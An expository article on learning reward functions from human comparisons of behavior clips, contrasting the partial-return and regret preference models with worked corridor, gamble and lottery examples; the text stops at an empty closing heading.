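# What people judge when they compare two pieces of behavior, and what reward learning makes of it

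## How a reward function is learned from comparisons of behavior

Reward learning from human preferences is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their choices between examples of behavior. A person watches two short clips of, say, a simulated robot trying to walk, and picks the better one. After several hundred choices, the method fits a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the robot does, so that the preferred clips tend to have higher totals. A learning algorithm then trains the robot to collect as much reward as it can. This approach is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use a version of it to fine-tune language models such as ChatGPT, in which people compare two written responses instead of two clips.

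These methods exist because many goals are easier to recognize than to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express that goal in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough attempt often produces behavior that scores well without satisfying anyone. The paper's experiments extended the approach to tasks that require large neural networks. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer. Each experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, which was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of answers, though the researchers saw no clear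 way to write a reward for backflips by hand. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of behavior. Using short clips required about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps that an agent (a robot or program) takes in an environment. The terms and symbols below follow *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), with the discount factor written out.

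A state $s$ is the agent's situation at one step, such as its position in a maze. An action $a$ is what the agent does in that state. A transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is a single step, consisting of a state, an action, and the next state. In a deterministic task the action determines the next state, while in a stochastic task chance also affects it. The reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the number that the reward function $r$ assigns to a transition. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A terminal state ends the task, and the agent receives no reward after it.

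The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. At $\gamma = 1$, delay makes no difference. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given step onward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$.

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that an agent can expect from state $s$ when it follows the policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect when it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

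$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher state value in any state. An asterisk marks values under optimal behavior, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, and "state value" without further qualification means $V^*$. The optimal advantage of an action is the difference

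$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The optimal advantage is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, because $V^*(s)$ equals the largest action value available in $s$. An action can therefore have a bad reward and still have the highest possible advantage. A driver who pays a toll on the only road home loses money, but no other action would have served her better, so the optimal advantage of paying is zero.

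In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function $r$. In reward learning, researchers assume that the choices of the rater, the person who compares the clips, depend on a hidden reward function $r$, and they estimate it as $\hat r$.

### From clips to a trained policy

In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, the agent acts for a while under its current policy, however clumsy, and the method cuts the recording into segments. A segment $\sigma$ is a short run of consecutive states and actions, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_{|\sigma|})$, and its length $|\sigma|$ is the number of transitions in it. In their experiments, each segment lasted between 1 and 2 seconds. Segments contain no reward information, so the rater sees a movie without a score.

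To choose which pairs to show raters, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward estimates on different resamplings of the raters' answers and picked the pairs on which the estimates disagreed most. They called this a crude substitute for asking the most informative question, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

The rater can then say that the left segment is better, the right one is better, the two are equally good, or she cannot compare them. The method drops the pairs she cannot compare and stores each remaining comparison as a triple $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu)$. The label $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1,0)$ if she chose $\sigma_1$, $(0,1)$ if she chose $\sigma_2$, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie.

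To get from these labels to a reward function, the method needs a preference model, a formula that takes a candidate reward function $\hat r$ and gives the probability $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$ that a rater with that reward function would choose $\sigma_1$ over $\sigma_2$. With the formula in place, a computer searches for the $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimizes the cross-entropy loss over the dataset $D$:

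$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)\in D} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big].$$

For a clear choice, only one of the two terms is nonzero. The choice adds $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ to the loss if the candidate gave the chosen segment a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave that segment only 0.1. Because confident mistakes add so much to the loss, the search moves $\hat r$ away from them. A tie adds least when the candidate gives each segment a probability of 0.5.

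The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with $\hat r$ in place of a hand-written reward. Christiano and colleagues ran all these steps at the same time. As the policy improved, it produced new behavior, raters compared clips of that behavior, and their answers corrected $\hat r$. These corrections mattered because a policy trained against a frozen estimate can exploit the estimate's weak points.

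A program can also stand in for the rater. It uses a known reward function and a preference model to label each pair. Researchers use these synthetic preferences to test whether a method recovers the known reward function. The results apply to people only to the extent that people choose the way the program does.

### The preference model: a statistic and a choice rule

Nearly all the preference models in this literature combine a segment statistic $f(\sigma)$, which reduces each segment to a single number, with a choice rule, which turns the numbers for two segments into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) wrote the statistic as a sum of some function $g$ over the segment's transitions, so the same formula covers rival accounts of what raters judge if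 only $g$ is changed.

Several statistics are in use. Partial return is the sum of the rewards within the segment. Regret measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of optimal ones, and it enters the formula with a minus sign because less of it is better. Bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the rater's own estimate of what will follow the last state. Partial return is the usual choice. Christiano and colleagues used it, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the return of a trajectory as the usual link between a reward function and the utility that drives a human choice. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents summed predicted reward, together with the cross-entropy loss, as the standard framework.

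The choice rule is almost always logistic:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}}.$$

The probability that the rater chooses one segment over the other depends only on the difference between their statistics. If the statistics are equal, she is equally likely to choose either segment. A difference of 1 gives the segment with the higher statistic a probability of about 0.73, a difference of 2 about 0.88, and a difference of 4 about 0.98. Many papers multiply the difference by a rationality parameter $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the rater chooses at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity, the probability that she chooses the segment with the higher statistic approaches 1, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. When the comparisons are the only data and the choices contain some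 noise, researchers can usually leave $\beta$ out, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

The logistic formula above follows from a 1959 proposal by the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. Yellott (1977) explains in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that each option $i$ must then have a positive scale value $v_i$, and that a person chooses $i$ over $j$ with probability $v_i/(v_i + v_j)$. If $f$ is the logarithm of the scale value, this ratio becomes the logistic formula. Luce's proposal also implies that odds multiply, which can be checked against data. If people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, they must choose A over C at 6 to 1, or about 86 percent of the time.

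Luce's axiom yields the ratio but does not connect the scale values to rewards. Connecting them requires the further assumption that an option's desirability is an exponential function of its reward. *LESS is More* (2020) calls the resulting formula the Luce-Shepard rule. The second name refers to Roger Shepard, who worked on perception and assumed in *Stimulus and response generalization* (1957) that the probability of confusing two stimuli decays exponentially with the psychological distance between them. The formula is also called the Boltzmann distribution, multinomial logit and, for pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 statistics paper. The Elo system in chess uses a closely related formula to predict who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

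*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a separate argument for the rule that does not rely on Luce. It starts from a person who settles for good enough, so that her choices fall short of the best available reward by $\epsilon$ on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The one with the greatest entropy, and so with no further assumptions about her, is the Boltzmann distribution, and its $\beta$ falls as $\epsilon$ rises.

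People may not follow the rule exactly, and Christiano and colleagues amended it. Under the original formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward between two segments widens, but people also make mistakes on easy comparisons. Their version therefore assumes that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, so the probability of choosing the better segment never exceeds 0.95. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls the Boltzmann assumption the standard model of human decisions, but proposes varying $\beta$, which is usually held fixed, so that less trustworthy comparisons carry less weight.

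One could also replace the logistic curve with another. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that each option has a true value, that a person perceives it with random error, and that she picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors are normally distributed, this gives a slightly different curve. But Yellott reports that Luce found the two theories' predictions virtually identical for comparisons between two options. The choice of curve is therefore probably not the largest source of error in a preference model. Changing the statistic, however, can reverse the model's prediction about which of two segments a person is more likely to choose.

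### Three segments in a corridor

A small example, simplified from a figure by Knox and colleagues, shows such reversals. It has two clips, each two steps long, from a grid in which every step has a reward of −1.

An agent stands in a long corridor with a goal at one end. Its state $d$ is its distance from the goal in steps. It can take one step toward the goal or one step away, and both actions always succeed. Every step gives a reward of $r = -1$, there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the goal, $d = 0$, is a terminal state. The best policy is to walk straight to the goal, which takes $d$ steps, so the optimal value of a state is $V^*(d) = -d$.

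A rater who knows the layout and the cost of a step compares segments from this corridor, each two steps long:

| Segment | Positions ($d$) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 4, 3 | toward the goal |
| Y | 5, 6, 7 | away from the goal |
| Z | 9, 8, 7 | toward the goal |

The agent moves toward the goal in X and Z and away from it in Y. X and Y start at the same distance from the goal, and Y and Z end at the same distance. X and Z contain the same two moves, but the agent makes them closer to the goal in X.

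Segments often start in different states outside toy examples too. Some earlier methods could reset the environment so that both segments began in the same state. Christiano and colleagues could not do this in their tasks, and they noted that different starting states make a comparison harder to interpret. They reported that their algorithm still performed well enough, even though the raters did not know how it worked.

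### What the label leaves open

Suppose the rater chooses X over Z. The database gains one triple, $(X, Z, (1,0))$. The triple is the same whether she liked that X ends close to the goal, thought the two were equally well played and picked one at random, or had some other reason that she could not have explained.

The cross-entropy loss cannot explain why a rater chose one segment over another because, as Knox and colleagues point out, it is under-specified until someone defines the preference model. Whoever runs the method must therefore choose a formula for a statistic before fitting the reward function. They can later check how well that statistic predicts choices and compare it with others, but the learned reward function already depends on it. The formula is an assumption about why the rater chose a segment, since the data record only which one she chose. This leaves open what people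 judge when they compare two pieces of behavior, and what the method has learned if they judge something other than what the formula assumes.

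## Partial return: adding up the reward inside the clip

Partial return, the sum of the rewards inside a segment, leaves out everything that happened before the segment or would happen after it. With the logistic choice rule, the preference model is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r \,-\, \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r)}}, \qquad \Sigma_\sigma r = \sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} r_t .$$

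At −1 per step, the two-step corridor segments X, Y and Z all have a partial return of −2, so the model gives a probability of 0.5 in every comparison among them. If the model is right, a rater who sees the agent approach the goal in X and retreat from it in Y has no reason to prefer either. The same happens in any task where the reward stays constant until the end. Knox and colleagues list chess, Go and soccer as examples. A clip from the middle of a game contains no win or loss, so a good move and a blunder have the same partial return.

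In other cases the model ranks two segments in an order that looks wrong. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to hit the wall, but the clip ends first. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape reduces the second clip's reward while the crash happens after the first clip ends. Partial return also counts luck in full, so a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return even if buying it was a bad decision.

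### Where the assumption comes from

The standard reference for partial return is the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They called a set of preferences "generated by" a reward function if the segment with the larger sum of rewards is always preferred. Their logistic formula does not discount later rewards, and they note in a footnote that this models a rater who does not care when things happen within the clip. They thought a discount would also be reasonable, either chosen in advance or inferred from the rater's answers. They collected comparisons in a way that closely followed a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who had defined reward by the distance to an unknown target policy and tested their method only on simulated answers.

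Christiano and colleagues gave their raters instructions that nearly describe partial return. Raters had to "select the one in which better things happen" and consider only events they saw in the clip. Raters who judged an Atari game first played it for five minutes. The researchers then asked them to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, raters could treat its play as average, but a clip that showed it dying was definitely bad.

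For the simulated robots, the researchers also specified what counted as better. One task required a robot arm to stay close to a red dot. A clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance throughout was better than one in which it was near the dot for part of the time and far away for the rest. A sum of rewards can produce this ranking if the penalty grows faster than the distance. If the penalty is the squared distance, two steps at distance 1 give a total penalty of 2, while one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 give a total of 4. The researchers also removed a penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the robot's joints) from the tasks, because raters could not see torques on video.

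The instructions gave these raters a lot of help in judging clips the way the formula assumes, so the method's success with them is little evidence of what people judge without such instructions.

Even so, the learned rewards gave credit to behavior that usually comes before high reward. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the raters with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. On the simulated robot tasks, training with 1,400 of these synthetic labels worked slightly better than training on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was better shaped because it also rewarded behavior that leads up to high reward. The program compared only the reward inside each clip, so this effect came from the fitting and not from the judgments. One likely cause is that a label covers a whole clip and does not specify which step earned the reward. A step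 that often comes just before a rewarding one appears in many winning clips, and the fitted function can give it some of the credit.

In the racing game Enduro, the agent has to pass other cars, which it rarely manages by trying moves at random. An agent trained on human raters' answers outperformed one trained on the game's own score, probably in part because the raters tended to reward any progress toward passing a car. If they had added up the game's rewards, two clips in which no car passed another would have been tied. One can still describe these raters as adding up rewards, but only under a reward function that rewards progress. Such a function helped in Enduro, but it can also mislead an agent.

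### Why it spread

Partial return is easy to compute because it is just the sum of a neural network's reward estimates for the steps in a clip. Using a plain sum also lets standard training methods adjust the network directly to fit the labels. The trained network gives a reward for every step, which is what an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs.

A statistic that uses state values takes more computation than partial return, because state values depend on the best policy, which depends on the reward function. In principle, the program has to solve the whole task again for each reward function it tries. Knox and colleagues avoided this with an approximation when they fitted their regret model, but it still ran more slowly than partial return.

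Partial return is also a sensible measure of good decisions in some comparisons. If two segments start in the same state, both continue to the end of the task, and chance plays no part, the one with the higher partial return contains the better decisions overall, since nothing of value lies outside either segment. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask for comparisons of whole trajectories instead of short segments, to reduce the damage from a wrong preference model. This loses some of the human time that short clips save.

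By 2022, according to Knox and colleagues, nearly all recent work on learning from segment comparisons assumed partial return. Their list includes the best-known projects that fine-tune language models, such as ChatGPT.

### A gamble that leaves the labels unchanged

Knox and colleagues asked whether people's answers would be enough to learn what they want if people really did judge segments by partial return. A preference model is identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all possible segments are enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. This standard is lenient, because the learned reward function may differ from the true one in any way that leaves the best behavior unchanged. Knox and colleagues proved that their regret model meets this standard and found three situations in which partial return does not.

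The first involves a rater who always chooses the segment with the higher partial return. An agent can play safe, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth $\tfrac12(11) + \tfrac12(-10) = 0.5$ on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe.

Only three one-step segments are possible in this task: a win, a safe choice and a loss. With either prize, the rater prefers the win to the safe choice and the safe choice to the loss. Because the labels are the same for both prizes, the method can't use them to determine whether the agent should gamble. They give only the order of the outcomes (ordinal information), while a decision about risk requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another (cardinal information).

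The same problem can arise when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose an agent can leave a building through a nearby door for a reward of −4, or walk to the next room and leave from there for a reward of −1 on each of the two moves. The detour totals −2 and is the better choice. If each of its moves gives −3 instead, the detour totals −6 and the agent should use the nearby door. A rater who compares single moves ranks the nearby door last in both cases. Longer segments would solve this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar one for any fixed segment length.

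Real raters make mistakes, and how often they make them can supply the missing information. Suppose a rater follows the logistic rule with a rationality parameter $\beta$ of 0.1. If the prize is 11, she chooses the win over the safe choice 75.0 percent of the time and the safe choice over the loss 73.1 percent of the time. If the prize is 9, the first percentage falls to 71.1 and the second stays the same. The gamble is worth taking exactly when the first percentage is higher than the second.

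Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) gave a general version of this defense in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They proved that if a rater's choices are noisy and follow the logistic rule, unlimited comparisons between segments of every length determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the task. Noiseless comparisons contain less information about the reward function. They never determine its scale, and in some tasks they reveal only which transitions have higher rewards than others and which rewards are positive, negative or zero.

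This result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and on unlimited data. Distinguishing 75.0 percent from 73.1 percent by two standard errors would take about 4,000 answers to each of the two questions. If $\beta$ is 1, a rater offered the prize of 11 would choose the safe outcome over the win only about 17 times in a million.

Knox and colleagues found that noise in partial-return labels helped with one gamble but not with another. They built small grid worlds in which some cells contained a gamble, and a program labeled 3,000 comparisons for each grid. When the gamble could win 100 or lose 1,000, noisy labels led to near-optimal behavior in all ten grids, while noiseless labels did so in none. When the gamble could win 1,000 or lose 50, neither kind of label led to near-optimal behavior in any grid.

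### A constant added to every reward

The second failure occurs with noisy labels as well. If one adds a constant $c$ to the reward of every step, the partial return of a segment rises by $c|\sigma|$. Two segments of the same length rise by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change:

$$\big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r + c|\sigma|\big) - \big(\Sigma_{\sigma_2} r + c|\sigma|\big) = \Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r .$$

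Adding 2 to every reward in the corridor turns −1 into +1. Segments X, Y and Z now have a partial return of +2 each, and the model still gives a probability of 0.5 in every comparison. But the best policy reverses, and the agent now does best by never reaching the goal, because reaching it ends the rewards.

A constant can have this effect only if episodes vary in length. If every episode lasts 100 steps, adding $c$ raises every total by $100c$ and leaves the ranking unchanged. Fixed-length episodes are therefore one defense, and Christiano and colleagues used them in all their tasks. Where an episode would have ended early, for instance because a robot had fallen over, they replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. The reason they gave was that ending an episode when the robot falls reveals that falling is bad, and they wanted the agent to learn this only from the raters.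 Knox and colleagues suspect that partial return's weakness in variable-length tasks may be part of why fixed lengths became common.

Other researchers deal with the missing constant by normalizing the learned rewards, limiting their range or penalizing large values. Christiano and colleagues, for example, shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero because the labels do not determine the constant. Such measures select one reward function from many that fit the data equally well. Knox and colleagues object that the papers do not discuss what this selection assumes about people's wishes. An average of zero gives some steps a positive reward, whether or not anyone wants the agent to linger there.

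In an appendix, Knox and colleagues propose a stopgap for determining the constant from the labels. They treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves, fix the reward there at zero, and include segments that reach this state before their last step. Adding a constant to every reward before the end then changes which labels the model predicts. In the corridor, such a segment W might start one step from the goal, reach it, and spend its second step there. Its partial return is $-1 + 0 = -1$, compared with −2 for X, so the rater chooses W over X with a probability of 0.73. Adding 2 to every reward before the end raises the partial returns to +1 for W and +2 for X, and the probability of choosing W falls to 0.27.

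Skalse and colleagues make the same assumption about terminal states, but they also allow comparisons between segments of different lengths, in which the constant does not cancel out. They can therefore recover the exact reward from noisy labels, while Knox and colleagues find that a constant remains undetermined.

In tests on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, leaving out these early-ending segments made the partial-return model perform worse but did not seem to affect the regret model. With human raters' comparisons from a delivery game, leaving them out severely harmed the policies learned with partial return.

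Knox and colleagues still call the fix imperfect. The zero comes from the researcher's knowledge of the task, not from the raters' answers. It may also misrepresent a rater's judgment. If finishing one task frees the agent for other useful work, she may see some value in the time that follows.

### One-step segments and the discount factor

The third failure concerns the discount factor. With discounting, the partial return of a segment is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. A one-step segment has only the $t = 0$ term, and $\gamma^0 = 1$, so its partial return is the same for every discount factor.

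The discount factor can still decide which policy is best. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 on its first step and then ends, while another gives nothing for two steps and 3 on the third. The second path is worth $3\gamma^2$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, that is 2.43 and the second path is better. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, it is 0.75 and the first path is better. Comparisons of single steps show how the rewards 0, 1 and 3 compare, but not how a rater weighs delay.

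Researchers can avoid the problem by supplying the discount factor themselves, as Skalse and colleagues do. This value is then one more assumption that they cannot correct using the labels. Knox and colleagues point out that the most prominent applications to language models use segments of length one.

### Simulated raters that add up rewards

Many of the programs that stand in for raters in tests also choose by partial return. They answer immediately, whereas human answers take time to collect. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around such programs, with two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They considered it unrealistic to test methods only on a perfect rater, as earlier papers had done, so they defined six simulated ones:

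| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Chooses the segment with the larger sum of rewards |
| Stochastic | Follows the logistic rule with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both sums are below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two sums are close |
| Myopic | Multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip |

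The two leading algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested learned fairly well from correct labels but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic raters. On the harder of the walking tasks, labels from the skip and equal raters were more useful than those from the oracle.

All six raters start from the sum of rewards inside the clip. They differ in how reliably they report that sum and how they weight its parts, but none of them accounts for where a clip starts or what is likely to follow it. In the corridor, even the myopic rater gives X, Y and Z the same score, $-0.9 - 1 = -1.9$. The benchmark can therefore test whether an algorithm tolerates careless raters, but not whether people judge something other than partial return.

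Several papers from 2026 follow the same approach. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) bases its perfect labels on the sum of a simulated user's rewards over the segment, and its noisy labels combine all five imperfections from Lee and colleagues. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), simulated experts compare 50-step trajectories by their summed reward. Some experts have a $\beta$ of −1, which makes them tend to choose the worse trajectory. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw their labels from a logistic rule applied to the returns of whole trajectories.

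Simulated labels can also be used to measure accuracy. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that generates extra labels from a few given ones. Its reported accuracy, between 67.0 and 98.8 percent on seven tasks, is how often its labels agree with scripted ones. Researchers also have to decide how noisy a simulated rater should be. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses labels that follow a known reward function, scaled so that the average preference probability is 0.9. Noisy labels contain cardinal information about the reward, so the noise level affects how much a method can learn from them.

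Other recent work departs from partial return. The simulated raters in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) compare two actions in the same state by their optimal advantage. The simulated raters in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) weigh three features of the whole trajectory. The researchers then alter 16 or 28 percent of the labels to imitate human error. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model compares scenes of a robot arm. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses crowdsourced labels for its walking and maze tasks.

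## Regret: judging decisions against the best available ones

Partial return gives segments X and Y from the corridor the same score, although the agent walks toward the goal in X and away from it in Y. Knox (2023), in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, showed an audience a similar pair and expected them to prefer the agent that approached the goal. Both agents collect the same reward, but the one that retreats is making mistakes. Knox and colleagues therefore proposed scoring a segment by its regret, which is how much the agent can expect to lose by acting as it did instead of optimally.

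### The loss at each step

Assume for now that every action has a certain result. An agent that acts optimally from state $s_t$ will collect $V^*(s_t)$. After one action, it has received $r_t$ and can still collect $V^*(s_{t+1})$. The regret of that step is the difference between the two amounts:

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma_t) = V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big].$$

The subscript $d$ stands for deterministic. The result is never negative, because $V^*(s_t)$ is the most the agent can get from $s_t$. In the corridor, a step from 5 to 4 has a regret of $-5 - (-1 - 4) = 0$. A step from 5 to 6 has a regret of $-5 - (-1 - 6) = 2$, because the agent gets $-1$ for the wasted step and will get another $-1$ for the step that undoes it.

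The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. For a segment of two steps, this is

$$\big[V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\big].$$

The value of the middle state, $V^*(s_1)$, appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every intermediate state in a longer segment, which leaves

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_{|\sigma|})\big).$$

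Partial return is still part of this score, but the values of the first and last states now count too:

| Segment | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Y | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Z | −9 | −2 | −7 | 0 |

The regret preference model uses the same logistic rule as before, with negated regret as the statistic:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}.$$

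A rater who judges by regret chooses X over Y with probability logistic(4), about 0.98, and Z over Y with the same probability. She is indifferent between X and Z because both agents walk straight toward the goal. X ends much closer to the goal, but it also started closer, and an agent's regret does not depend on how good its starting position was.

### Taking out luck

When outcomes depend partly on chance, a good decision can turn out badly. The deterministic formula for regret doesn't separate luck from the quality of the decisions, so an optimal segment with bad luck can have more regret than a suboptimal one.

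To correct this, Knox and colleagues isolate the luck in each step. Before anyone knows the result, an action is worth $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ on average. Afterwards it has turned out to be worth $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The difference is the effect of chance, and adding it to the deterministic regret of the step removes the outcome from the formula:

$$V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] + \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] - Q^*(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t).$$

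What remains is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. The regret of a segment is therefore

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

An optimal segment has zero regret under this formula whatever its outcome, and any other segment has positive regret. In a deterministic task, chance has no effect at any step, so the two formulas agree.

A lottery illustrates the difference. A ticket costs 1 and pays 10 with probability 0.01, so buying it is worth $-1 + 0.01 \times 10 = -0.9$ on average. Declining is worth 0 and is the better choice, so the value of the first state is 0. Every last state also has value 0 because nothing happens afterwards.

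| Segment | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Effect of chance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and wins | +9 | −9 | +9.9 | 0.9 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both purchases have a regret of 0.9, since they are the same decision. A rater who judges by regret prefers declining to the winning purchase with a probability of about 0.71. The deterministic formula gives the winning purchase a regret of −9, which is lower than any decision could have if judged on its merits. A rater using that formula would prefer the winning purchase to declining more than 99.9 percent of the time.

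In a task with chance, the deterministic formula can still be useful. With its sign reversed, it is the change in expected return, which describes a rater who cares how things turned out and where they ended up. Knox and colleagues remark that it would suit people who judge by outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat the two as separate preference models. They also point out that raters who judge by different standards supply different information about the lottery. Preferences based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while those based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

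### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model, unlike partial return, is identifiable for segments of any fixed length. The theorem requires only that the rater choose the segment with less regret more than half of the time, and each segment half of the time when their regrets are equal. It therefore does not depend on the logistic curve, and it also covers a rater who never makes a mistake.

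The proof relies on the fact that regret has a floor. No segment can have a regret below zero, and only optimal segments have a regret of exactly zero. The argument then runs as follows:

1. With unlimited data, a reward function that minimizes the loss must predict the same choice probabilities as the true one for every pair of segments. It therefore ranks all segments in the same order.
2. The segments at the top of that order are the ones with zero regret. These are the optimal segments under the true reward function and also under the learned one.
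3. Every action in an optimal segment is an optimal action in the state where the agent takes it. Every optimal action also appears in some optimal segment, because the agent can take it and then continue optimally.
4. The top of the ranking thus reveals all the optimal actions in every state. A policy is optimal if it uses only those actions, so the two reward functions have the same optimal policies.

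Partial return has no such floor. The highest partial return in a task may come from a lucky gamble or from a segment that ends just before a disaster, so the segments it ranks highest may not show good decisions.

The cases where partial return fails illustrate the theorem. In the gamble that wins 11 or loses 10, gambling is optimal and has no regret, while playing safe has a regret of 0.5. If the prize is only 9, playing safe has no regret and gambling has a regret of 0.5. The rater's choices therefore reverse when the best policy does, even if she never makes a mistake. Knox and colleagues explain this using von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. A rater who judges by regret ranks lotteries, meaning whole distributions of possible outcomes, and these rankings supply the missing cardinal information.

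Adding a constant to every reward can also change the rater's choices. Suppose the discount factor in the corridor is 0.9, which keeps all values finite. At −1 per step, X has a regret of 0 and Y a discounted regret of about 2.03, so the rater chooses X 88 percent of the time. If the constant raises each reward to +1, the best plan is to stay in the corridor forever, which is worth 10. An agent several steps from the goal can still do this after a step in either direction, so X and Y both have zero regret and the rater chooses X half of the time.

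The discount factor affects even one-step segments because it enters through the state values. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and 3 two steps later, taking the immediate reward has a regret of $2.43 - 1 = 1.43$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it has no regret, and the first step toward the later reward has a regret of 0.25. This assumes that the rater discounts exponentially, but Knox and colleagues note findings from psychology and economics that people typically do not.

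Knox and colleagues also tested the models on limited data. A program labeled pairs of three-step segments in 100 random grid worlds, once by regret and once by partial return, and each model learned from the labels that matched it. The regret model led to near-optimal behavior in more of the grid worlds than the partial return model did at every dataset size, with or without noise in the labels. About 86 percent of the comparisons between the two models were statistically significant.

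Both the theorem and this test concern what a method could learn if raters judged by regret. They are a reason to want such raters, but not evidence that people judge this way.

### When regret and partial return agree

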